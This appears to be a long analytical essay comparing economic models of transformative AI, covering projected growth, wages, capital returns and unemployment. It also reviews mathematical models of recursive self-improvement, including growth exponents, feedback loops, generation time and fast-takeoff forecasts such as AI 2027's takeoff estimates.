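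Replacing the UN's 2017 population forecast with the 2024 one cuts China's projected share of world GDP in 2100 from 25.6 to 14.9 per cent, a bigger change than going from business as usual to transformative AI. AI matters more for the United States, whose share rises by about three percentage points with the new forecast and by eleven with transformative AI.

In the three scenarios, faster automation barely changes how labour income is divided among American workers. The high-skilled group receives about 42 per cent of it in 2050 in each scenario, while labour as a whole receives 63, 56 or 40 per cent of national income. Most of the added inequality is therefore between people who own capital and people who don't. To study a breakthrough that eliminates junior office jobs but spares senior ones, a modeller would have to bring back something like the skill bias of the 2024 paper.

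### RAND's two worlds

In Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report, AI adds workers. The report compares two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people. In Agent World, AI systems can replace them completely, and output is

Y = K^α·[A·(L_H + ω·L_AI)]^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology, L_H is the number of human workers, L_AI is the number of AI agents, and one agent does the work of ω people. The number of agents is χ·K_C, where K_C is the stock of computing hardware and χ is the number of agents that one unit of hardware can run.

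Both worlds also have a research equation, in which more researchers produce more technology but each advance makes the next one harder. AI tools make each human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive. In Agent World, AI agents join the research workforce, and each counts as 1 to 20 people.

Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with random values. χ ranges from 0.00001 to 0.01, yearly spending on computing hardware from 0.3 to 10 per cent of GDP, and ω from 1 to 10. The price of hardware falls by 15 per cent a year in every run, and human population growth slows gradually from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent.

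From a random date between 2026 and 2030, agents can also replicate themselves. Sytsma's example formula then multiplies χ by (P₀/P)^η, where P₀ is the 2025 price of hardware, P is its current price and η lies between 0.1 and 1. With η at 1 and a takeoff in 2030, χ jumps to 2.25 times its starting value, then grows by about 18 per cent a year to reach 26 times that value by 2045. With η at 0.1, it reaches only 1.4 times that value by 2045. The "takeoff" is therefore a level shock followed by a growth-rate shock to how many agents the hardware can run.

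| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

The report's headline figure is that mean annual growth is 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World than in Tool World. Compared with a world without AI, Agent World's growth is 4.0 points higher. The median gap between Agent World and Tool World is only 2.6 points, because a minority of runs with explosive growth pulls up the mean.

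Those runs distort the comparison of GDP even more. On average, Agent World's economy in 2045 is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. But an economy that grew at 5.8 per cent for twenty years would be only about 2.1 times as large as one that grew at 2.0 per cent. With Agent World's median rate, the ratio is less than 1.7. Sytsma reports that Agent World is larger by several orders of magnitude in some runs, and a few such runs are enough to raise the average. In about 2 per cent of runs, Tool World's economy is slightly larger, because there is little computing power and the agents use it badly.

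Sytsma trained a random forest (a statistical method that averages many decision trees) to predict the growth gap from the inputs. The strongest predictor was χ, the input with the thousandfold range, for which Sytsma acknowledges that there is no direct evidence. Spending on computing hardware and the research productivity of agents were also strong predictors.

The simulations don't fully support one of the report's policy conclusions. In runs where agents make up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce, Agent World's growth advantage by 2045 exceeds 25 percentage points a year, but the advantage is small when their share is below 25 per cent. Sytsma infers that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. However, the agents' share is an outcome of each run. It is high when hardware is abundant and supports many agents, conditions that also raise output directly.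 A country that replaced its researchers with AI to reach 90 per cent would therefore not necessarily get the same growth.

In Agent World, bringing the takeoff forward by one year has a median value of 60 per cent of a year's GDP, with a range from 20 to 380 per cent between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The model assumes that its AI systems are safe and that workers move smoothly into new jobs, so this value excludes any harm that rushing might cause.

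The report gives no results for wages or inequality. It offers little information on interest rates either, because the model fixes the share of income that people save. But agents and people are perfect substitutes in the model, so competition would hold a person's wage to 1/ω of what an agent earns, or a tenth if ω is 10.

### Three scenarios from Anthropic's institute

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) follows the American economy only until 2030 and attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. Anthropic, an AI company, published the paper through its own institute, and some of the data on current AI use come from its Claude models. The paper states that its views are the authors' own.

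Here AI takes over or assists with tasks. Three quantities determine how much productivity rises: m, the share of all work tasks that AI affects, d, the fraction of those tasks actually performed with AI, and a, the gain each time, measured as a logarithm. To a first approximation, the rise in total factor productivity is

Δ ln TFP ≈ 0.6·m·d·a

where 0.6 is labour's initial share of income. In the extreme scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14 per cent. (The exact solution is 13.4.) Two further inputs determine what happens to workers: the share of AI use that replaces people instead of assisting them, and the number of new human tasks for each task that AI automates.

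| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of these done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
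| Average wage, relative to no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Net return on capital (6.5% without AI) | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Cognitive jobs are management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62 per cent of American workers. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so AI affects only these jobs. People who lose them have to look for other work, such as electrical work or caring, and in the extreme scenario many are still looking in 2030, when 17.9 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Those already in other jobs do very well, because their labour has become scarce relative to everything else.

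In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all the GDP gain goes to owners of capital, whose income rises by 81 per cent. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at its old level and still leave everybody else more than 20 per cent better off. They point out that no new technology has ever led to transfers on this scale.

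Most of the 15.4 per cent annual growth in the extreme scenario comes from adoption. Between mid-2026 and 2030, the share of the economy's work done with AI (m times d) rises from 1.4 to 30 per cent, a factor of 21. The gain per task (a) rises linearly from 0.45 to 0.80, a factor of less than two. Both m and d follow S-shaped curves, with m levelling off at 62 per cent of tasks and d at 100 per cent use. If the scenario continued far beyond 2030, only a would still be growing, by 0.10 a year, and the formula would then give at most 3.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth. The 15.4 per cent rate is therefore closer to a temporary peak than to a new permanent rate.

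The model has no separate equation for recursive self-improvement. Korinek and colleagues say that its gains "can be thought of as being hard-coded" into a. AI does help research a little, because it raises GDP and research receives a set share of GDP. Even in the extreme scenario, the extra research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030. If research funding stayed at its 2030 level relative to the path without AI, the eventual gain would be about 10 per cent, but it would take decades. Korinek and colleagues say these effects are likely a lower bound, because better ideas in their model never lead to better AI.

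### How much depends on capital and wages

One of the paper's two robustness checks changes the sign of a main result. It concerns the elasticity of capital supply, which is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the price of renting capital rises by 1 per cent. The authors use 3, which is half of a long-run estimate but higher than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They justify it by the speed at which companies can finance and build data centres.

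| Extreme scenario in 2030 | Elasticity 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to no AI | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage, relative to no AI | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Net return on capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and the higher charge takes the gain that would otherwise have gone to wages. In the substantial scenario, too, the average wage falls below its path without AI at an elasticity of 1. Workers fare worst when AI replaces many of them but does the job only slightly more cheaply, because income then moves from labour to capital with little extra output to share.

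The interest rates in the table may be too low because the model doesn't connect the return on capital to economic growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that including this connection could raise the return substantially. Benzell and Ye's model includes it, which is partly why their interest rates react so strongly.

The other check varies how slowly wages in cognitive jobs adjust. In the extreme scenario, if they adjust at once, they end up 42 per cent below their path without AI, and only 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If half of the adjustment takes about seven years, these wages end up 3 per cent above that path, but 24 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. GDP changes much less, from 37 to 29 per cent above its path without AI. Wage rigidity therefore matters much more to a government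 planning unemployment insurance than to an economist who reports only GDP.

### The same automation in twenty years or in five

The extreme scenario differs from the modest one in seven inputs, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the damage comes from speed. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh had earlier run a cleaner experiment in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over the simplest ones first. In two of their scenarios, machines become able to do all human work, after 20 years in one and after 5 in the other.

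Wages eventually collapse whether full automation takes 20 years or 5, because once machines can do everything, nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Until then, automation lowers wages by pushing workers into the tasks that remain, while new capital raises output and with it the demand for those tasks. Over 20 years, capital has time to build up, and wages can rise for a good while before they fall. Over 5 years, automation proceeds faster than investment, and wages collapse within a few years.

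The capital supply check in the 2026 paper can therefore serve as a rough test of how much the speed of a breakthrough matters. An elasticity of 1 resembles a breakthrough so sudden that few new data centres and factories are ready, and an unlimited elasticity resembles one slow enough for investment to catch up completely. With the same amount of automation, the average wage differs by almost 40 percentage points between the two. The comparison no longer holds once every human task is automated, because no supply of capital can then keep wages up.

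### Who sets the speed, and where the loop is missing

| Model | Who sets the speed of automation | Do firms choose whether to adopt? | Does AI improve AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzell and colleagues | The modeller, through capital's share in the frontier technology | Yes, by comparing the costs of capital and labour | No |
| Sytsma | Partly the model, since the number of agents depends on investment | No | Only by paying for more agents |
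| Korinek and colleagues | The modeller, through m, d and a | No, adoption is an input | No |
| Korinek and Suh's two scenarios | The modeller, through the date of full automation | Machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply | No |

The models also cover such different periods that their headline numbers are hard to compare. Relative to a world without faster AI, Benzell and Ye's main scenario adds about 2 percentage points to annual American growth until 2050. Agent World adds 4 points on average until 2045, and Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario adds about 8 over three and a half years. Only Benzell and Ye's model lets a country decline the technology because it costs too much, which is why world GDP in 2050 barely changes in that model. If adoption were compulsory there, firms in poor countries would have to use machines that cost more than the workers they replaced.

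Sytsma's model comes closest to the loop that Good described. Agents do research, research raises output, and part of the output pays for more hardware, which runs more agents. But an agent in 2045 is no better at its work than one in 2025. Research doesn't affect the price of hardware either, which falls by 15 per cent a year however many agents work on better chips. In Epoch AI's GATE, by contrast, research spending also raises the effective computing power on which automation depends.

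In the other models, a user who expects AI to design its own successor in 2028 has to express that belief as parameter values by hand. In Korinek and colleagues' model, this would mean a steeper path for a, or a higher m by 2030. The model would then calculate wages and unemployment for that path, but it couldn't be used to check whether there would be enough chips, electricity and research effort for it.

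## When does self-improvement accelerate, and when does it fade?

Most of the economic models described so far leave out the loop in which AI improves AI. The simplest equation that contains it is dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the level of AI technology, k sets the pace, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly existing technology speeds up further progress. The existence of a loop proves little unless we also know how strong it is. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips.

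### Three regimes

Let g₀ be the growth rate of A at the start. For any p other than 1, the solution is

A(t) = A₀·[1 − (p−1)·g₀·t]^(−1/(p−1))

If p is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and A reaches infinity at t = 1/((p−1)·g₀), which is called a finite-time singularity. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is below 1, the bracket keeps growing, so A rises forever but its growth rate falls towards zero.

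The table shows how many times its starting level A reaches if g₀ is 1 per year:

| After | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 2 years | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 | infinite |
| 3 years | 10.5 | 20 | 98 | |
| 4 years | 18.9 | 55 | 3,125 | |
| 5 years | 32 | 148 | infinite | |

After one year, the path for p = 1.2 is about 22 per cent higher than the path for p = 0.8, a gap that rough measurements of AI progress could easily miss. After four years, it is 165 times as high. Each doubling of A takes 13 per cent less time than the one before when p is 1.2, and 15 per cent more when p is 0.8.

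The date of the singularity depends only on p and the initial growth rate. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) prove more generally that if dA/dt is always at least kA^p, with p above 1, the same formula gives the latest possible date. If p is 1 or less and k stays bounded, there is no singularity.

The small model in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) shows how much the timing of the singularity depends on the exponent p. It measures AI by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months while humans do the engineering. When AI reaches the human level, set at 100 times its present level in the main example, it takes over the engineering and p jumps to 2. The human phase lasts ten years, and the singularity follows 2.2 years later. Misjudging the human level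 by a factor of ten moves the date by just under five years. But if p were 1.2 after the handover, the second phase would last nearly eleven years instead of 2.2.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. He reads a singularity as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality at some earlier point. The equation can still describe reality well for a while, and capabilities may increase greatly even if that period is short.

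### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent p follows from assumptions about research. In the equation by Charles Jones, now with a constant δ for the productivity of each researcher,

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, so progress fades.

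Steady growth therefore requires a growing workforce. The growth rate of A is constant when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, so A grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research. If r is 2, software efficiency doubles twice each time research input doubles.

Now let AI do all the research. If A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, a stock c of computing power supplies L = cA units of labour. Substituting this into the equation gives

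dA/dt = δ·c^λ·A^(1−β+λ)

So p = 1 − β + λ, which is above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, that is, when r exceeds 1. Kendiukhov's p of 2 corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, meaning that ideas never get harder to find.

Whether progress accelerates depends on r alone, but how soon the singularity comes also depends on β, because p − 1 = β·(r − 1). Suppose g₀ is 1. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, then r is 1.25, p is 1.2, and the singularity comes after five years. Halving λ to 0.5 and β to 0.4 leaves r at 1.25 but lowers p to 1.1, which delays the singularity to ten years.

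When r is below 1, progress fades only if computing power stops growing. Suppose human research labour has been growing at a rate n, so technology grows at r·n. If AI takes over and computing power grows at the same rate n, research labour grows at n plus the growth rate of A, and technology growth settles at r·n/(1 − r). The loop has multiplied the long-run growth rate by 1/(1 − r), which doubles it when r is 0.5 and makes it five times as high when r is 0.8, without self-sustaining acceleration.

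The condition gets stricter if people still do part of the work. If human and AI labour combine in a Cobb-Douglas equation, with exponent s on AI labour, p becomes 1 − β + λ·s, and acceleration requires r·s to exceed 1. At s = 0.5, r must exceed 2.

There are two opposing objections to this derivation. Ord points out that the model describes a "labour explosion", in which the same kind of AI worker becomes ever cheaper to run. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model lets the number of researchers substitute for their ability. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's own model separates efficiency, the research output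 per unit of computing power on automated tasks, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Efficiency gains then act like adding more automated researchers, and only capability gains let them do tasks they previously couldn't.

The objection about ability is more serious because it concerns the step L = cA, on which the rest of the derivation depends.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) treat AI as a continuation of automation and ask a similar question about a whole economy. The answer depends on what machines take over. If they produce all goods, output is A·K, where A is technology and K is capital, and the growth rate can rise without bound while output stays finite at every date. If they produce all ideas, dA/dt = K·A^φ, where φ = 1 − β. Capital grows along with technology, so this behaves like dA/dt = A^(1+φ),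 and there is a singularity whenever φ is above zero. Aghion and colleagues also warn of Baumol's cost disease, in which essential activities that are hard to improve tend to hold back overall growth.

### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues generalise the condition so that it doesn't depend on a particular equation for research. They draw a diagram in which arrows connect each input to what it helps produce, and every arrow has an elasticity. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives that loop's strength. In their baseline model, the strengths of all the loops add up to a total elasticity, which is the local value of p. The acceleration sustains itself if this total is above 1, and progress fades if it is below 1.

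The baseline model has two loops. In the first, existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first loop has a strength of 0.4. In the second, a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises research output by 0.25 per cent, so its strength is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The total is 0.9, which is below 1, so progress fades. If research output rose by 0.35 per cent instead, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

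Money can add further loops, since more capable AI earns revenue that pays for chips and data. When several stocks grow at once, the condition depends on the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix that records how strongly each stock speeds up the growth of every other, rather than on the simple sum. In the model, this reduces to a new sum, in which the capability loop contributes 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or 0.83. If a 1 per cent gain in capability raised revenue by 0.1 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in training chips and data raised capability by 2 per cent, the economic loop would add 0.2, bringing the total to just above 1. Economic loops are slower, however, because building chips takes time.

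Cunningham and colleagues' own rough calibration puts today's loops below the threshold, though strengthening.

### How an acceleration can start and then stop

The elasticities can change as AI improves. If research needs two inputs that cannot easily replace each other, adding more of one helps less and less while the other stays scarce. For example, AI adds little by writing experiments faster than the chips can run them. The same happens if people still have to judge which experiments are worthwhile, or if better training methods need data nobody has collected. In each case, one elasticity in the loop falls, which lowers the total.

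Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes whose compute requirements add up, so that overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, and AI improves only A₂. If A₁ and A₂ start out equal, a hundredfold improvement in A₂ raises A by a factor of only 1.98. The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ falls from 0.5 to about 0.01.

Training compute can impose a harder limit. In an extreme case, better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to use them, so with a fixed amount, capability eventually stops rising. One counterargument is that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because computing power kept growing. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips might look for different ones.

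Growth accelerates temporarily if, for example, p starts at 1.3 and falls by 0.1 with each doubling of A. The growth rate peaks after three doublings, at 37 per cent above its starting value, returns to that value after six, and then falls below it. If the initial growth rate is 1 per year, the first six doublings take 3.4 years. A is then 64 times its starting level, compared with 30 times if growth had stayed at its initial rate.

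Algorithms could also improve ever faster while broader abilities lag behind, because the self-improvement loop depends only on the abilities that help with AI research. Broader abilities would accelerate too only if the effect of better algorithms on them did not weaken too quickly.

### The time for one trip round the loop

The equations so far assume that every small gain feeds back immediately. In practice, somebody has to train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. Ord shows that this delay, called the generation time, determines whether a singularity is possible.

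If each round of self-improvement takes a fixed amount of time, capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds can happen by any date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each round adds A², where A is current capability. The corresponding continuous equation has a singularity, meaning that it reaches infinity in finite time, but the step-by-step version gives doubly exponential growth (an exponential in the exponent), which is extremely fast.

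Ord's theorem sets two requirements for a singularity. Generations must shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and their gains must add up to infinity. Exceeding one requirement does not make up for missing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, A stays finite at every date, even if each generation multiplies it by 2^A. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, A reaches infinity after about 100 years, even if that generation adds only 1/n.

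Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, which Ord recounts, meets both requirements. Computing speed doubles in two years, and the AI researchers running on the faster computers then need one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after that, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than an eighth of a year, speed rises only 64-fold in those four years and then keeps doubling eight times a year, which multiplies it by 256 annually.

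Ord considers such a floor very likely. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but the gains from this alone would soon run out. Better pretraining (the main phase of training a model) takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. He therefore expects that an explosion could begin with exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens the loop, become exponential again at machine speed, and then level off at some ceiling.

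Ruling out a singularity does not guarantee safety. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the shape of the growth curve would stay the same, but each year would bring a decade of progress.

### What a finite record cannot settle

Even in continuous time, the equation dA/dt = A·log A gives doubly exponential growth and no singularity. Ord suggests this could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Kendiukhov's paper includes the same case.

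This makes it hard to infer the future from measurements. For a general equation dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over all levels from A₀ upwards. Measurements cover only some of those levels, and two functions that agree on the measured levels can differ at higher ones. Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. Fitting dA/dt = kA^p to this growth would give p above 1 and a date for the singularity. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would remain finite at every date.

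Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic, and propose tests based on logged data, such as how fast improvement rises with capability, that should either "certify safety or flag genuine risk". Ord's argument is a reason not to rely on the tests for this, because a slope measured today is weak evidence about capability levels that no system has reached. The argument applies less to their proposed controls, such as caps on power use, because an enforced cap also limits f at higher levels, so its effect doesn't have to be extrapolated from past growth.

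The value of p also depends on the choice of measure. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the underlying odds of winning have risen exponentially. This gives p = 0 for Elo and p = 1 for the odds. Whether there is a singularity depends less on the scale, because if A goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. For example, the average time between an AI's mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on a given set of tasks.

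### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists ask how many people each infected person infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to AI research with a reproduction number

R_AI = χ·a/σ

Here a is the potential boost to later research from a small gain in capability, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the expression is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

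This is closely related to the condition derived above. If capability is the logarithm of A, the research equation has a boost of λ and a hardening rate of β, so R_AI equals r. More chips or researchers speed up progress in Burtsev's basic model but leave R_AI unchanged, just as δ and c do not appear in p. We therefore can't be sure from the speed of progress alone whether the threshold has been crossed.

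Delay limits the speed here too. A small gain can grow at a rate of at most ln(R_AI)/τ, where τ is the length of the development cycle, no matter how much research is under way. If R_AI is 1.5 and a cycle takes half a year, the gain can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year.

Burtsev then adds a limit to what the current research approach can achieve, near which σ rises without bound and R_AI falls to zero. In his scenarios, AGI lies halfway to this limit and superintelligence at 80 per cent. He sets the pace so that AGI would take 24 years without feedback, and varies only a:

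| Boost (a) | Peak R_AI | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In this table, the time from AGI to superintelligence depends more on the accumulated boost to research than on whether R_AI exceeds the threshold of 1. With a at 3, R_AI barely exceeds 1, and only for a period that ends well before AGI, yet the step from AGI to superintelligence takes a sixth of the time. With a at 15, and ignoring the delay, the feedback makes research about 650 times as productive by the time of AGI, so the short final step largely follows from the value chosen for a. Burtsev says that no direct estimates constrain a, and that he chose the values to show different regimes.

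Several laboratories can cross the threshold together even if none does so alone. For example, if each of three laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.6 on its own and gains another 0.25 from each of the other two, the group's reproduction number is 1.1.

In this model, a scientific breakthrough gives AI more room to improve but does not directly make it more capable. If the limit on capability doubled when AI had reached 80 per cent of it, R_AI would immediately become six times as high, and an acceleration that had ended could start again.

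### Which shock fits which regime

In the growth equation, a jump in A behaves like a level shock only when p = 1, where the lead it creates stays constant in percentage terms. Suppose A doubles at the start, with k unchanged and an initial growth rate of 1 per year before the jump. At p = 0.8, the lead shrinks from 100 per cent to 43 per cent within five years. At p = 1.2, A is about 180 times as high after four years as it would have been without the jump, and the singularity comes after 4.35 years instead of 5.

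A level shock is a better way to model a one-off increase in research effort when r is below 1 and the workforce keeps growing at its old rate. If effort rises tenfold and r is 0.5, technology ends up about 3.2 times as high as it otherwise would, and growth returns to its old rate. The approximation is good if that return is quick compared with the period the simulation covers.

A growth-rate shock suits a loop with r below 1 that growing computing power sustains, and the factor 1/(1 − r) gives the size of the shock. It also suits Ord's machine-speed phase, in which the loop has become as short as possible. A pulse can represent an acceleration that runs into a bottleneck or reaches the limit of a research approach. But a pulse returns growth to its old rate, whereas growth drops below that rate in the example with a falling p, so the modeller should check what happens after the acceleration.

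None of the three can represent growth that keeps accelerating, whether or not it reaches a singularity. A constant growth rate of about 2 per year reaches the same level after four years as the path with p = 1.2 in the first table, but the level it gives is more than four times too high after two years and too low by a factor of nearly twelve after four and a half. A modeller who wants accelerating growth has to include the growth equation itself in the simulation and decide at what level of technology it stops applying.

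## How large and how fast a jump do fast-takeoff arguments imply?

A modeller could take the size and duration of a shock from arguments for a fast takeoff, but few of them give numbers for both. The claim "from human level to superintelligence in a few days" gives a duration but doesn't quantify the jump. The modeller has to work out how big the jump is and which premises produce it.

### Returns on intelligence

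Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is about the returns on what he calls cognitive reinvestment. Capability explodes if each round of self-improvement enables a bigger one, but the process fizzles out if each round enables only a smaller one. In the growth equation, the outcome depends on whether p is above 1.

Much of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution. Within a few million years, brains roughly tripled in size, and a lineage of apes went on to build spacecraft. Selection pressure probably didn't grow much in that time, so he concludes that the returns on better brains can't have diminished steeply. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has replied that chimpanzees are bad at science and engineering because evolution wasn't selecting their ancestors for either, whereas AI companies have been trying to make their systems useful all along. This weakens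 the analogy a good deal, since a sudden jump is less likely in an ability that developers are already trying to improve.

The 2013 paper argues about the shape of the curve but doesn't derive a duration. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvement, once past a critical point, reaches superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes this line as representative of the fast-takeoff view.

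The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same idea into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose the AI supplies all the effort, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, and linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, p is 2 and there is a singularity.

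Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Most of what people now call a fast takeoff would be moderate on his scale.

His formula doesn't easily produce a takeoff lasting days. Suppose AI software triples in efficiency every year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues assume, until AI takes over the work and p becomes 2. The singularity then comes after about eleven months. For it to come within a week, progress would have to be about 47 times as fast on the first day. Bostrom's faster routes therefore rely on an overhang, a store of gains that an AI can collect at once, such as computing power that existing software uses badly or a library of human knowledge that the AI hasn't read yet. In a simulation, an overhang is a level shock. Both overhangs look smaller now than they did in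 2014, because AI companies run their chips at full capacity and train their models on much of the internet.

### Small innovations and a test based on output

The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson argued that progress in AI, as in other fields, comes mostly from many small innovations that firms sell, share or copy. If so, no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world, because its rivals would soon have its improvements and it would depend on theirs.

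This is mainly a claim about who grows, and Hanson himself expects growth to be fast. He has suggested that if the next change in economic growth resembles the earlier shifts to farming and industry, world output could double every few weeks or months. In a simulation with many countries or firms, the disagreement would be over whether the shock hits one of them or all of them.

Christiano proposed a test based on the growth of world output, which requires no definition of intelligence. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes first. His argument for a slow takeoff is that a slightly worse AI will exist before any transformative one and people will already be using it to make money, so output would start to accelerate early.

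"Slow" is a misleading word for this, because doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year. The test for a slow takeoff also allows growth that is heading for a singularity. For example, if output follows the growth equation with p = 2, it can double in four years, then in two, then in one. The economy would be eight times as large after seven years and would reach infinity one year later.

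None of the large economic models covered so far clearly reaches even the first doubling on its central figures. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, American economic growth reaches 15.4 per cent a year. At that rate, which is probably temporary, output would take nearly five years to double. At the average growth rate in Sytsma's Agent World, it would take about twelve years.

### A century of research in one year

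The most detailed numbers for a fast takeoff come from the background material to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding part of AI research as well as the best human engineer but much faster and more cheaply. It assumes that this AI exists in March 2027 and that the computing power for training stops growing then. The next stages are an AI that matches the best human researcher, one that is vastly better, and finally a superintelligence that is far better than the best human at every cognitive task.

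For each step, they estimated how long people would need to reach it without AI, on a fixed stock of hardware, and then how many times faster AI would make the work.

| Step | Human-only time (median) | Research speed-up, start to end of step | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
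| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

(The four years apply if the first superhuman coder isn't already a superhuman researcher. They give a 15 per cent chance that it is, in which case the first step takes no time.)

If the logarithm of the speed-up rises steadily from m₁ to m₂ as the work progresses, a step that needs H years of human-only research takes

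H·(1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the second step, that is 19 × (0.04 − 0.004)/2.3, or 0.3 years. The formula also gives 0.16 years for the third step, so it evidently describes how the forecast works.

Altogether, about 118 years of research happen in roughly one year, and most of the compression comes from the later speed-ups. The same research would take about five years if the speed-up never rose above 25 times, and about 24 years if it stayed at 5 times.

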